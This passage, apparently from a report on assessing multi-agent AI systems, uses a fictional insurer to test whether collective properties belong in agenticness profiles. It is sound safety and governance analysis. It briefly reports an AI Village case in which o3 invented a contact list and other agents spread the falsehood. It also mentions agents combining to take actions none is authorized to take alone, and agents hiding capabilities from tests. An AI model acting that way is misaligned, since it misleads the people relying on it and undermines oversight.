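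They argue that agents can reach a higher level of functional agency together than any of them can alone, and that developers who test only individual models underestimate both the group's abilities and its risks. They draw on existing research in several fields and don't report measurements of any group. Functional agency also concerns only how freely a system chooses the means to a given goal, so a high level wouldn't show whether the system has a goal that nobody gave it.

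### Real disagreements and different meanings

The six papers differ in what they count as the unit of analysis. The effect of one change to the insurer, letting all sixteen handlers message one another, shows how much this matters:

| Source | Unit | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | A group and its risks | Network effects become a greater concern, without a grade |
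| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | One system | None on a handler's profile |
| Tibebu and Shemtaga | One AI agent, plus an index for the group | Social autonomy rises if handlers use the links, and the index rises |
| Fourie | A type of agent | None |
| Miehling and colleagues | A whole system | A higher level is possible if the messages help the group adapt |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | A group that may be one agent | Unknown until somebody tests whether one goal predicts the group better |

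Tibebu and Shemtaga disagree with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel about what belongs in an agent's profile. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem only weakly supports their position, because it would be the same without social autonomy. The theorem's dependence on loop size fits better with the view of Hammond and colleagues, who treat the network as a condition around the agents.

Hammond and colleagues also list emergent agency beside network effects, as if the two were causes of the same kind. In the voting simulation, however, changing the decision rule was enough to change whether a country was predictable as one agent, which suggests that collective agency follows from structure. An assessor who wants to prevent emergent agency should therefore look at the rules by which agents combine their decisions.

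Fourie's collective legal agent partly answers the impossibility theorem in the Accountability Horizon. The theorem requires shares of responsibility for individual members, but a customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refuses can sue the company without knowing which agent made the mistake. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if only the collective as a whole must have contributed, and they leave a method for assigning responsibility to coalitions to a later paper. Their theorem still matters inside the company, where somebody has to decide which agent to change and which employee should have stepped in.

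Elsewhere the papers seem to disagree only because they use "agency" and "autonomy" for different things. The group index of Tibebu and Shemtaga rises with the members' independence from their supervisors, which the test of Jørgensen and colleagues does not measure. Twenty obedient agents that carry out one manager's plan would score close to 0 on the index, yet the manager's goal alone would predict their behavior very well. Twenty fully independent agents with unrelated aims could score close to 1 and fail the test.

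A group that passes the test could be graded as one system on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, without adding a dimension. The group's grades might differ from its members'. For example, a handler gets A.3 for autonomy, but the insurer's 21 agents would get A.4 if they counted as one system, because the checkers would be part of that system and the only outside control would be the staff who hear appeals.

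## Testing whether each property is a dimension or a risk factor

Autonomy is both a dimension of agenticness and a risk factor. A system that acts with less supervision is more agentic, and it can also do more harm before anyone stops it. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who develop agentic products, 8 of 35 participants worried that an agent's autonomy would lead it to break the rules they had set. Participants also associated goal complexity with inaccurate results, adaptability with results that nobody can reproduce, and complex environments with attacks on the agent's resources.

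A property can be both a risk factor and a dimension of agenticness. All six collective properties can make failures more likely, but it is an open question whether any of them is also part of what it means for a system to be more agentic.

### Five tests

- **Single-agent test:** Is the property undefined or trivial for one agent? If so, adding it to the profile leaves the grades of every lone agent unchanged. Autonomy fails this test, so a failure doesn't prevent a property from being a dimension. It only shows that the property isn't purely collective.
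- **Direction test:** Does more of the property always mean more agency? A scale from 0 to 5 needs one end that is more agentic than the other.
- **Risk-only test:** Can the property change while the group pursues the same goals, in the same setting and with the same supervision, so that only the risk moves? If it can, its level isn't part of being agentic.
- **Bearer test:** Does the property belong to the group, to pairs of agents, or to the group's surroundings and history? A profile describes a system, so its grades shouldn't change when nothing in the system has.
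- **Overlap test:** Do the members' existing grades already count the property? If they do, one fact will raise two grades.

The top row of the table gives the answers that a new collective dimension would need.

| | Trivial for one agent? | More always means more agency? | Can only the risk change? | Belongs to | Already in members' grades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New dimension** | Yes | Yes | No | The group | No |
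| Number of agents | Yes | No | Yes | The group | Partly, in efficacy |
| Coupling density | Yes | No | Yes | Pairs (strength), the group (density) | No |
| Network structure | Yes | No | Yes, but not always | The group | Partly, in autonomy |
| Heterogeneity | Yes | No | Yes | Pairs | No |
| Information asymmetry | Partly | No | Yes, but not always | Pairs | No |
| Selection pressure | No | No | Yes, at first | Surroundings and history | Partly, where a framework grades adaptability |

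No property has all the answers that a dimension needs, and all six fail the direction test.

### A thousand copies and a team of ten

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model attempt the same task separately, while a team of ten agents divides the task and shares its findings. The group of copies is a hundred times as large, but it isn't strictly a collective because the copies don't interact.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) sets a limit on what the copies can achieve. When every agent sees the whole task, extra agents only add samples from the same distribution. Their value can't exceed that of the best choice among independent answers, which researchers call pass@n. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

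$$\text{pass@}n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with ten attempts and 99.996% with 1,000. On a task like this, the copies would beat almost any team of ten. But each copy pursues the same goal in the same way as it would alone, and someone outside still has to pick out the right answer. The figure for 1,000 attempts also assumes that they are independent. If the copies share a single draw 60% of the time, as the insurer's checkers did in the earlier calculation, the chance drops to about 41%.

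Extra copies add nothing on some tasks. One example is detecting the ring of claimants who send one small fraud to each of the insurer's sixteen handlers. A handler that sees only one claim can't detect the ring, so *p* is 0, and it would still be 0 with 1,000 separate handlers. A team of ten that compared claims might find the ring on the first day. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent behaviour from "mere accumulations", and the separate copies are an accumulation.

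A distributed denial-of-service attack is a harder case for this view. Thousands of machines send requests to a website until it fails, which no single machine could do. Here the number of agents gives the group a power that its members lack, and the agents need no links to each other if they all have the same instructions. But this is a gain in impact, which the profile already grades as efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect "dramatic spikes in efficacy" when developers put agents into services with hundreds of millions of users, and they suggest scale of impact as a possible addition to their efficacy matrix.

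Larger groups can also do worse. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents play a guessing game in which each agent names a whole number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. In 7,150 games with 3 to 15 copies of GPT-4.1, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%, which compounds to a cut of about 63% when going from three members to fifteen.

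This evidence comes from one game with one model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more optimistic about much stronger systems, whose collective intelligence may grow with population size and interaction density, given enough computing power. But it leaves open how much, if anything, a group of similar language models gains from being a group.

### Links, differences, information and selection

**Coupling density** is undefined for one agent because its formula divides by *n*(*n* − 1), which is zero. It fails the direction test because every message uses tokens that an agent could have spent on its own attempt. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* therefore concludes that interaction helps only when the information is worth more than the resources used to get it. Coupling density also fails the risk-only test. If the insurer let any checker take any claim, faults would persist more easily, but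 the 21 agents would still settle the same claims under the same supervision.

**Heterogeneity** is sometimes essential. In Riedl's game, ten agents that always name the same whole number can only reach multiples of ten, so they can never hit a target of 47. But according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews Riedl's experiments, performance improved only when the agents were both different from one another and well integrated. A scale of heterogeneity would therefore have no clear top.

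Heterogeneity can affect risk without affecting agenticness. Running the checkers on models from four families would let fewer bad claims through, even if their instructions and authority stayed the same. Reid and colleagues list monoculture collapse as a failure mode. In this report's terms, similarity among the agents is the condition that makes that failure more likely.

Both **information asymmetry** and **selection pressure** exist in some form for a single agent. A handler can know things that its manager doesn't, and training can push one model towards bad habits. This doesn't settle the single-agent test, because the group version of each property may contain something extra. Information asymmetry does have something extra in a group, since even a complete list of what each handler hides from the insurer's staff wouldn't show which handlers lack one another's facts.

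Selection pressure can also change a group without changing any of its members, as when the routing rule shifts claims towards quick handlers. But Hammond and colleagues' section on selection deals mainly with how individual agents behave among other agents, and they cover the goals and capabilities of the whole group in their section on emergent agency. The table therefore has "no" for selection pressure and "partly" for information asymmetry.

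Increasing selection pressure or information asymmetry does not consistently make a group better or worse. Equally strong selection can produce opposite results depending on whether it rewards accuracy or speed. More asymmetry usually makes a group worse at its task, but a reversed scale with full sharing at the top would not work either, because sharing everything uses tokens and spreads private data, and in Schottmüller's bargaining example both sides gained by knowing less.

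Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to vary information while holding the reasoning task fixed, and success fell by more than half when groups had to pool their facts. Such a large drop is hard to describe as a change in risk alone. Other changes clearly affect only risk, such as when a handler can't see a customer's earlier payments. This makes no difference to most claims but raises the chance that somebody goes over the annual limit.

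Selection pressure is more a property of the agents' environment and history than of the agents themselves. On the first day of a new routing rule, every handler works as it did the day before, and only what is likely to happen later has changed. If the assessor treats the routing rule as part of the system, selection becomes a way for the system itself to learn. Frameworks that grade adaptability, such as the OpenAI paper's and Bent's, would then already count it.

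### Network structure and acting as one

Network structure is the strongest candidate for a dimension because it may determine whether a group agent exists. Peter French's test for a corporate agent, which Fourie reviews, depends partly on structure because it requires an organisation chart as well as decision rules.

A proof by Jørgensen and colleagues supports part of this idea. It shows that, under their conditions, a group whose members have fixed policies and respond to nothing can't usefully count as an agent. The members must therefore get information through some channel, though it needn't be a chain of command. Jørgensen and colleagues mention an improvising jazz ensemble and a school of fish avoiding a predator as groups that people see as single agents, and neither needs a leader.

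Their voting simulation is the best evidence that organisation matters, but it shows the effect of only one of French's two requirements, the decision rule. It doesn't test the other, the chart, because the model connects every citizen to every other under all three voting rules. Only the rule that turns votes into a pollution level changes, and that is enough to determine whether a country is predictable as one agent. An assessor with a perfect map of the links among citizens couldn't tell the three cases apart.

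Riedl's main experiment, with groups of ten, points the same way. The agents couldn't message one another in any version, and all of them received the same feedback, so the structure was constant. Riedl changed only the prompts:

- With plain instructions, the groups showed strong patterns over time but little alignment between agents.
- With a different persona for each agent, such as an occupation and personality, the agents developed stable differences.
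- With personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do, the differences complemented one another and served the group's target.

Riedl describes the groups with the last set of prompts as integrated, goal-directed units. The experiment shows that a group can become more unified while its links stay the same. It wasn't designed to show that such a group beats a single agent, and Riedl doesn't claim this.

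One of Riedl's measures, the practical criterion, compares what the whole group reveals about its own future with what its members reveal separately:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

*V* is the state of the whole group, here the gap between its total and the target, and *X*<sub>k</sub> is agent *k*'s contribution. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. A positive *S* means that the group's state predicts its future better than the separate predictions from each member's contribution added together.

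In one example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random. The group's state is 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise, and it carries over to the next round. Either choice alone gives 0 bits of information about the next state, but the group's current state gives 1 bit, so *S* = 1 − 0 = 1. If the two agents instead always make the same choice, and the group's state is that choice, each agent's choice gives 1 bit, so *S* = 1 − 2 = −1.

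Sixteen identical handlers acting in perfect unison would score 1 − 16 = −15 by the same calculation. Riedl acknowledges that redundancy can make the score negative even where real synergy exists, and therefore also tests pairs and triplets of agents. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' test, the same handlers could easily count as acting as one, since a single goal might predict their behavior very well. The two tests measure different kinds of unity, and their results can differ most for a monoculture.

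Unity itself, as distinct from the structure that helps to produce it, fails the direction test. It is a plausible candidate for a dimension because Jørgensen and colleagues treat collective agency as a matter of degree, and collective agency is trivial for a lone agent. But if the insurer told all 21 agents simply to pay out as little as the law allows, the group would become more unified and less agentic, because one simple goal would predict the agents' behavior better than before and their goal complexity would fall.

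Unity is better understood as an entry condition. Bent sets a test that a system must pass before it is graded, and unity could play the same role for groups by determining whether a group should have its own profile. The evidence for unity includes network structure, the decision rules and the agents' instructions. As an entry condition, unity is more important than the other five properties, but it is not a scale. This fits Fourie's typology, in which collective agency has no degrees.

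### The case for adding dimensions

Regulators might use the grades to set the strength of oversight, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to match an agent's independence. An A.1 agent may need only periodic review, for example, while an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Such a rule applies to agents one at a time, but Reid and colleagues argue that a collection of safe agents may not itself be safe.

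Such a rule would also be easy to avoid. Suppose the insurer dropped its checkers and had the handlers approve one another's payments. Each handler would still need outside approval for its critical step, so all sixteen would get A.3. A rule that begins at A.4 would cover none of them, even though the insurer's staff would still hear about a claim only on appeal. One agent doing the whole job would get A.4, so the insurer could escape the rule by splitting the work among several agents, without adding any human control.

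Banks face a similar problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents by twelve classes of action, from those without side effects to those that expand the agent's own powers, such as creating sub-agents. Several agents together can carry out an action that none of them is authorized to take alone. At the insurer, a handler can propose a payment but not release it, and a checker can release a payment but not propose it, so together they can pay money out.

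The proposed remedy is to test the system as a whole and to record the action class and control points of the whole chain in a composite profile. This supports the demand for group-level rules but not for new dimensions, because the composite profile applies the existing action classes to a larger unit. Grading the insurer's handlers as one system would work the same way and give the group a grade of A.4.

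The best argument for new dimensions is that a composite profile can still miss differences in risk. Graded as one system, the insurer's 21 agents would get the same four grades whether or not the checkers shared the handlers' model. A rule based on those grades would treat the two versions alike, although one lets through many more bad payments.

Four of the six properties could be added as dimensions without regrading single agents such as AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. With one agent, the number is always 1 and there are no links, structure or differences, so the extended profile reduces to the old one. Selection pressure would need a new grade because a lone agent already faces it. Information asymmetry would too, unless the grade covers only asymmetry between agents. The result also depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the system. A Waymo car is one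 agent, but two Waymo cars that meet at a junction are a collective, so the old profile is enough only if the assessor is grading the car and not the fleet.

### The case against

A new collective dimension would count some facts twice. A handler already gets A.3 instead of A.4 because of its link to a checker. If the profile also graded network structure, that link would count there too. The problem is worse when the whole group has a profile. Suppose adding a coordinator lets the insurer's agents balance claims against repair costs and raises the group from GC.3 to GC.4. If the coordinator also raised a structure grade, one change would raise two grades. A regulator's rule for any system with two grades of 4 or more could then apply to the insurer's group because of the coordinator alone.

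The same problem affects anything that helps a system act. If a collective property makes the group better at pursuing goals, the improvement should appear in the group's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity or generality. If no improvement appears there, it's unclear why the property should count as agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat tools and memory this way. Memory can raise an agent's goal complexity by letting it act over longer periods, but memory has no dimension of its own. A link to another agent is much like a tool and should probably be treated the same way.

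This argument isn't conclusive, because the grades are coarse. A better arrangement of links could make a group noticeably more capable without raising it from GC.3 to GC.4. The arrangement can also be visible before anybody has tested the group, so it is useful evidence for a grade, as memory is, but it doesn't need a separate scale.

Grades on new dimensions could also rise without any gain in agency. If a regulator gave grade 1 to ten agents, 2 to a hundred and 3 to a thousand, the thousand unconnected copies would get 3 and the coordinated team would get 1. If the grade changed at 50 agents and the regulator counted running instances, the insurer's grade would rise on every busy day, when it has 69 instances, and fall again in the evening. If the regulator instead counted agents by memory and goal, a company could easily lower its grade by giving its handlers a shared notebook.

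Comparisons would also become harder. One profile clearly outranks another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Among the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade, this is true of three pairs out of six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outranks both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car outranks AlphaGo. If grades were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two random profiles outranks the other on *d* dimensions would be

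$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^d = 2^{\,1-d}$$

Two systems are comparable overall only if one grades at least as high as the other on every dimension. If grades were independent and never tied, the chance of this would be 1 in 8 with four dimensions and 1 in 512 with ten. Real grades tend to rise together, which is why more than 1 in 8 pairs among the four examples are comparable, but adding a dimension can never make an incomparable pair comparable. This matters less than it seems to, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't propose to rank systems overall, and a rule that applies to one grade at a time would still work.

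Rules can cover group risk without changing the meaning of agenticness. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a tool for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, classifies an agent's degree of agency but does not use that result to set the final tier. It scores control over other agents as a separate item, with levels for standalone agents, agents that supervise others and agents that orchestrate fleets. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats "single agent or multi-agent" as a dimension of risk rather than of agenticness, and recommends steps such as mapping the interactions between agents.

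### Efficacy has the same problem

The main objection to the five tests is that efficacy, an established dimension, doesn't pass all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that efficacy "helps determine the *level of risk*" of a system, and they describe the values in their efficacy matrix as levels of potential impact "and hence associated risk". If one dimension can include risk, it seems arbitrary to exclude collective properties for being about risk.

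Applying the tests to efficacy itself strengthens the objection. Suppose the insurer runs a handler in a test copy of its system, with invented customers and money, and the handler can't tell the difference. It reads the same kinds of documents, makes the same decisions and has the same supervision. Its efficacy still drops from E.3 to E.1 or E.2, because the environment is now simulated. Only the stakes have changed, so efficacy fails the risk-only test. It also partly fails the bearer test, because half of the grade describes the surroundings.

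Efficacy has two parts, and only the second causes this trouble. The first, shown in the rows of the matrix, is how much an agent can change its environment, which is plainly a matter of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a possible measure for this part called *empowerment*, an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs. It runs from 0 to 1, and they place constrained impact below 0.33 and comprehensive impact at 0.67 or more. The handler would have the same empowerment in the test copy as in the live system. The second part, shown in the columns, is how much the environment matters to human life and well-being, which is a question about consequences.

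One response is to take the environment columns out of efficacy and record the environment as a separate risk factor. Another is to accept that a profile mixes agency with risk, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do when they connect the grades to regulation. On the second approach, neither the risk-only test nor the bearer test is a good reason to exclude collective properties, because efficacy partly fails both and is still in the profile.

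The direction test still applies however one treats risk. More efficacy always means that a system can do more, or can do it where it matters more. The same isn't true of adding links, agents or more varied models. A regulator who wanted the profile to include risk would still have to decide whether a full mesh should score higher or lower than a hub, and the answer depends on the task and on what could go wrong. The objection therefore considerably weakens the distinction between agency and risk, but it doesn't provide a scale for any of the six properties.

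A narrower problem comes from a note in the same paper, where Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that, from the standpoint of systems theory, goal complexity goes together with the number of interacting components and how non-linear their relationships are. Later notes describe GC.4 goals in terms of dense networks of feedback loops. If "components" included agents, goal complexity would already count the number of agents and the density of their links.

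They seem to mean the parts of a goal, since the next sentence of the note is about subgoals. The insurer's claims process has three main parts (assigning a claim, assessing it and checking the result) but 21 agents. Hiring 144 more handlers would bring the total to 165 agents, but the goal would still have three parts. The number of agents matches the number of parts only when each agent has its own subgoal, and an assessor should then be careful not to count both.

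The direction test also depends on the definition of agency. Fourie cites Haidemariam's account, which has four pillars: intentionality, autonomy, adaptivity and sociality (existing among other agents, artificial or human). On this account, a system that deals with others is more of an agent than one that works alone, so a social grade would belong in the profile. But each member would get its own grade, as with Tibebu and Shemtaga's social autonomy, so link density and network structure still wouldn't be dimensions, even under this broader definition.

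## Writing up the assessment of one system

After measuring the insurer, an assessor has maps, test results and dated logs, but a manager or regulator needs a short record that grades the whole system and covers its six collective properties.

### Grading the 21 agents as one system

A group should have its own profile only if it acts as one agent. The insurer's chart of links and its decision rule suggest that its agents act as one, but nobody has tested whether a single goal predicts their behaviour, so the record should list this as an assumption. The group profile should exclude the nine repair firms' agents because they work for other principals.

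The group gets A.4 for autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales. It is close to A.5 for overpayments, which customers rarely appeal, and the assessor should note this beside the grade.

For efficacy, a handler has constrained impact and gets E.3. The group pays every customer and agrees prices with nine repair firms. Those effects last and reach well beyond one claim, so the group's impact is intermediate and its grade is E.4. Both grades put bank transfers in the physical column of the matrix. An assessor who preferred the mediated column would give the handler E.2 and the group E.3, so the group is one grade higher either way.

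Goal complexity is the grade an assessor is most likely to get wrong by reading only the design. The group gets GC.3 because it divides its goal into parts but doesn't reliably combine them. In the trial of 50 old claims, it got 20 right, while a single agent with every fact got 45. The design looks like GC.4, which requires balancing many subgoals, because the group assigns claims, assesses them, checks the results and bargains over repairs.

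Generality is G.2, as for a handler, since bargaining over repairs is closely related to settling claims.

The group's profile is therefore A.4, E.4, GC.3, G.2, compared with A.3, E.3, GC.3, G.2 for a handler.

### Two formats for the collective properties

An *extended profile* adds a grade for each collective property to the four grades in the standard profile. Alternatively, assessors can keep the standard profile and attach a separate list of collective risk factors, with each finding reported in its own units.

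No framework provides scales for the six properties, so the assessor has to invent them. One simple scheme is to express a property as a share between 0 and 1, multiply it by five and round. The number of agents isn't a share, so its grade is the nearest power of ten. The table shows both formats, using invented figures for a fictional insurer.

| Property | Scale in the extended profile | Grade | Entry in the separate list |
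|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Nearest power of ten | 1 | 21 agents, up to 69 instances, one principal |
| Coupling density | Link density | 1 | 36 of 210 possible links. A handler's error raises its checker's error rate by 36 percentage points. Other kinds of link not tested |
| Network structure | λ as a share of its value in a full mesh | 1 | The coordinator has 20 of the 36 links. A fault can persist if its spread rate is more than 0.18 of its repair rate |
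| Heterogeneity | Share of pairs on different models | 0 | One model throughout. Four checkers are worth about 1.4 independent ones and together miss about 6% of bad flagged claims |
| Information asymmetry | Share of a fully informed agent's right answers that the group loses | 3 | Checkers see only a summary of ordinary claims. 20 of 50 test claims right, against 45 |
| Selection pressure | Weekly advantage of the fastest-growing configuration | 0 | All handlers have the same instructions, so there is nothing to select among |

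Each entry should also have a date and a source, such as "message log, 1–30 September" or "200 old claims, each checker tested alone". The source matters because the 36 links come from a log, while the 6% comes from a model of how the checkers' errors overlap.

### Changing one thing at a time

Five changes to the insurer show how the formats differ. Each starts from the original system.

| Change | Extended profile | Separate list |
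|---|---|---|
| The four checkers move to four new models | Heterogeneity 0 → 2 | Joint misses fall from about 6% to 3.4% |
| Eight handlers move to a second model | Heterogeneity 0 → 2 | Joint misses stay at about 6% |
| Every agent can message every other | Coupling density 1 → 5, network structure 1 → 5 | 210 links. The threshold falls from 0.18 to 0.05 |
| Faster handlers get more claims each week | Selection pressure 0 → 1 | Wrong payments rise from 2.8% to 6% in 12 weeks |
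| More accurate handlers get more claims each week | Selection pressure 0 → 1 | Wrong payments fall from 2.8% to 2.1% in 12 weeks |

The first two changes get the same grade because the scale counts all pairs of agents. Moving the checkers gives 74 of the 210 pairs different models, and moving eight handlers gives 104 pairs different models, but only the first change puts different models on the same flagged claim. The 3.4% relies on the correlation from the *SynthAVE* study, so the insurer would need to confirm it. The second change might help a little, because half of the claims that checkers read would come from a model other than their own.

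The single decision to use a full mesh raises two grades and invalidates some earlier results. The assessor measured the checkers' errors while they worked alone, but in a full mesh they can see one another's verdicts and conform. Goal complexity also needs a new test, because agents that can all exchange facts might start to combine them.

The last two rows use the quick handler configuration from the routing example, again starting with 10% of claims. One rule favours it by 20% a week, and the other favours the careful configurations by the same amount. Because selection is equally strong in both rows, the two insurers get the same grade in the extended profile, even though wrong payments double at one and fall by a quarter at the other.

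A more refined scale could fix some of this. If heterogeneity counted only agents that check the same work, the first two rows would get different grades. But the assessor would then have to decide which agents those are at each company, and grades from two companies would no longer be easy to compare, although easy comparison was the main reason to use them.

The extended profile does have advantages. It is short, a regulator can write a rule around it ("test for spreading faults at coupling density 4 or above"), and an empty row is obvious. With a separate list, an assessor can leave out a property without anyone noticing, two assessors may choose different measures, and a hurried reader may stop at the standard profile, which stays at A.4, E.4, GC.3, G.2 in all five rows unless the new test changes goal complexity.

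The separate list is still the better format for anyone deciding what to fix, because its entries show whether a change helps. Most of its weaknesses disappear if every assessor uses the same six headings in the same order, with the same measure for each, and writes "not tested" where that is true.

### Risk factors at three levels of governance

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) is a report on this kind of assessment, funded by the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It defines a risk factor much as Hammond and colleagues do, but adds that an organisation can have a risk factor and still deploy successfully. An entry in the separate list therefore doesn't by itself mean that the system should not be deployed.

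The team has also changed how it classifies similarity between agents. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues called monoculture collapse and conformity bias failure modes. In the new report, a shared model and a tendency to conform are risk factors that lead to a failure called *false consensus*, in which agents reinforce the same wrong conclusion. This is clearer because an assessor can find a shared model before anything has gone wrong.

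The 2026 report sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Risk factors accumulate from one tier to the next:

| Tier | Risk factors it adds | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| **Singular:** one organisation governs every agent | Free-text hand-offs; no check against the overall task; shared models; conformity; models trained to serve one user; instructions that agents interpret differently from their author; delegation between agents; records scattered across agents; more activity than people can review; behaviour that arises only from interaction | The organisation |
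| **Federated:** several organisations share a set of rules | Unequal information or ability; different meanings for the same words; partly conflicting goals; many agents reacting alike to one signal; links through a shared environment; pressure towards strategies that win; new channels opened during use; no view into other organisations; commitments that one side can't undo | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework through its agreement and its infrastructure |
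| **Open:** no common authority | Infrastructure that agents reshape; agents that persist and accumulate resources; unknown counterparties; informal norms that become hard to change; verification systems that agents can attack; nobody able to set rules for all | Each organisation for its own agents. The rest needs collective action |

Some of the six collective properties have no row of their own here. The number of agents is covered mainly through the volume of activity, and network structure has no factor. Unequal information and the pressure towards winning strategies appear only in the second tier, although the insurer can have both among its own agents. An assessor who copied the first tier's ten factors into the record would have nowhere to put the weekly routing rule. Reid and colleagues call their lists selective, so these omissions limit how the lists can be used but are not mistakes.

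The insurer is also more elaborate than most real systems. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations connected their agents by design. Customer-facing systems often had one active agent at a time, which passed the whole original request to the next. The entry on information asymmetry would probably be short for a system like that.

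### What an assessor can still measure

Reid and colleagues warn that systems built to deal with people are easy to put in the wrong governance tier, because once a supplier or customer starts using an agent, the system contains an agent that the organisation doesn't govern. The 21 agents on their own look like singular governance, but the repair firms' agents put the insurer in the federated tier if the firms have signed common rules, and in the open tier if they haven't. Customers may also have an AI assistant file their claims, possibly without declaring it.

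Each tier reduces what the assessor can find out:

| Property | Insurer's own agents | Repair firms under common rules | Repair firms without common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Logs and the provider's bill | A shared register of agents | Number of identities seen, which may not match the number of agents |
| Coupling density | Full logs; planted errors in a test copy | Pooled logs; joint tests | The insurer's own messages; tests on simulated firms |
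| Network structure | Complete map | A map of the links in the pooled logs | Only the links to the insurer |
| Heterogeneity | Known models; tests of shared errors | Models that the firms must disclose; joint tests | Guesses from behaviour |
| Information asymmetry | Permissions and access logs | Disclosures that the rules require | Almost nothing that the insurer can verify |
| Selection pressure | Version history | Notices of changes; pooled price data | The insurer's own record of quotes |

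The middle column depends entirely on the agreement. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation can't observe which models its counterparties use unless the rules require disclosure. Where no shared test environment exists, they suggest testing against simulated counterparties, but the simulations depend on guesses about how the real ones work. The insurer could therefore learn far more if its repair contracts required firms to name their model, give notice when it changes, and take part in joint tests. It could also stop its coordinator from bargaining with firms that refuse, since the tier depends on the organisation's choices and not on how capable its agents are.

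Counting is particularly unreliable in the open tier. Reid and colleagues recount that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Similarly, nine names on repair quotes could belong to nine firms or to one.

### Common errors and their signs

The easiest mistake is to copy a member's grades to the group. The insurer's system would then get A.3 and E.3 instead of A.4 and E.4, and the difference could decide whether a rule for A.4 systems applies. A group profile identical to a member's suggests this mistake if no test of the whole system supports it. Identical grades can be correct, but the record should then cite the test that produced them. Reid and colleagues suggest introducing faults in a test copy, for example by removing an agent, delaying a reply or corrupting a message, to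 see whether the system contains the fault or makes it worse.

Another error is to record the links the designers intended instead of those observed. A map that matches the design exactly and cites no log or dates is suspicious. A case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, shows what such a map can miss. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

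The false belief spread through the file without a message, so a log of messages would have missed that link. It spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies, which is a reason not to treat a good heterogeneity entry as protection against spreading errors.

Human oversight can also be documented without working in practice. Suppose the insurer has staff approve every payment above £10,000 and asks for a lower autonomy grade. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known bad cases to the staff's queue and counting how many they catch under a normal workload. If staff approve nearly all the bad cases, the grade shouldn't change.

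Assessors may also treat an unknown value as a low one, typically by entering a 0 or "low risk" with no test beside it. Suppose the assessor extends the heterogeneity grade to all 30 agents without knowing which models the nine repair firms use. If all nine use the insurer's model, the grade is 0. If each uses a different model, none of them the insurer's, 225 of the 435 pairs of agents differ and the grade is 3. The accurate entry is "0 to 3, models not disclosed", but an extended profile with one number in each box has no room for it.

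Finding nothing in a test doesn't make a value zero either. If the coordinator never reveals its price limit in *n* trial negotiations, and the trials are independent, the highest leak rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 50 trials, *p* is about 6%. The uncertainty is greater for other firms' agents. Reid and colleagues point out that a test can show that an agent has a capability, but can't show that the agent lacks a capability it has a reason to hide.

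Adding unlike quantities into one score produces a number that means very little. The insurer's ten grades in the extended profile add up to 19. Moving the four checkers to new models makes the system safer but raises the total to 21, while the speed rule doubles wrong payments within 12 weeks and raises the total only to 20. Reversing the heterogeneity scale would fix this comparison, but it would give fewer points to clashing conventions and more to identical blind spots, so the assessor would still need to know which agents check each other. The units also differ. One more point for the number of agents means ten times as many agents, while one more point for coupling density means 20 percentage points more of the possible links. A total or a single red or green label with no units beside it is the sign of this error.

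The last common error is to keep using a record after a model update. All 21 agents use one base model, so an update changes all of them. The heterogeneity grade stays at 0 because they remain identical, so nothing in the extended profile shows that new tests are needed. But the 0.6 correlation between checkers, the 36-point effect of a handler's error and the 20 right answers out of 50 were all measured on the old model. The number of agents, the permissions and the design of the links probably stay the same, though the agents may use those links differently.

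A record can also go out of date even if the insurer changes nothing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of others, and six months later competes with dozens for scarce slots. They recommend comparing an agent with its own earlier behaviour and regularly updating the test environment. The insurer should do both. It should rerun the same old claims after every update so that the results are comparable, and add recent claims so that the test includes new kinds of fraud. The simplest check is to compare the model version in the record with the one on the provider's latest bill.
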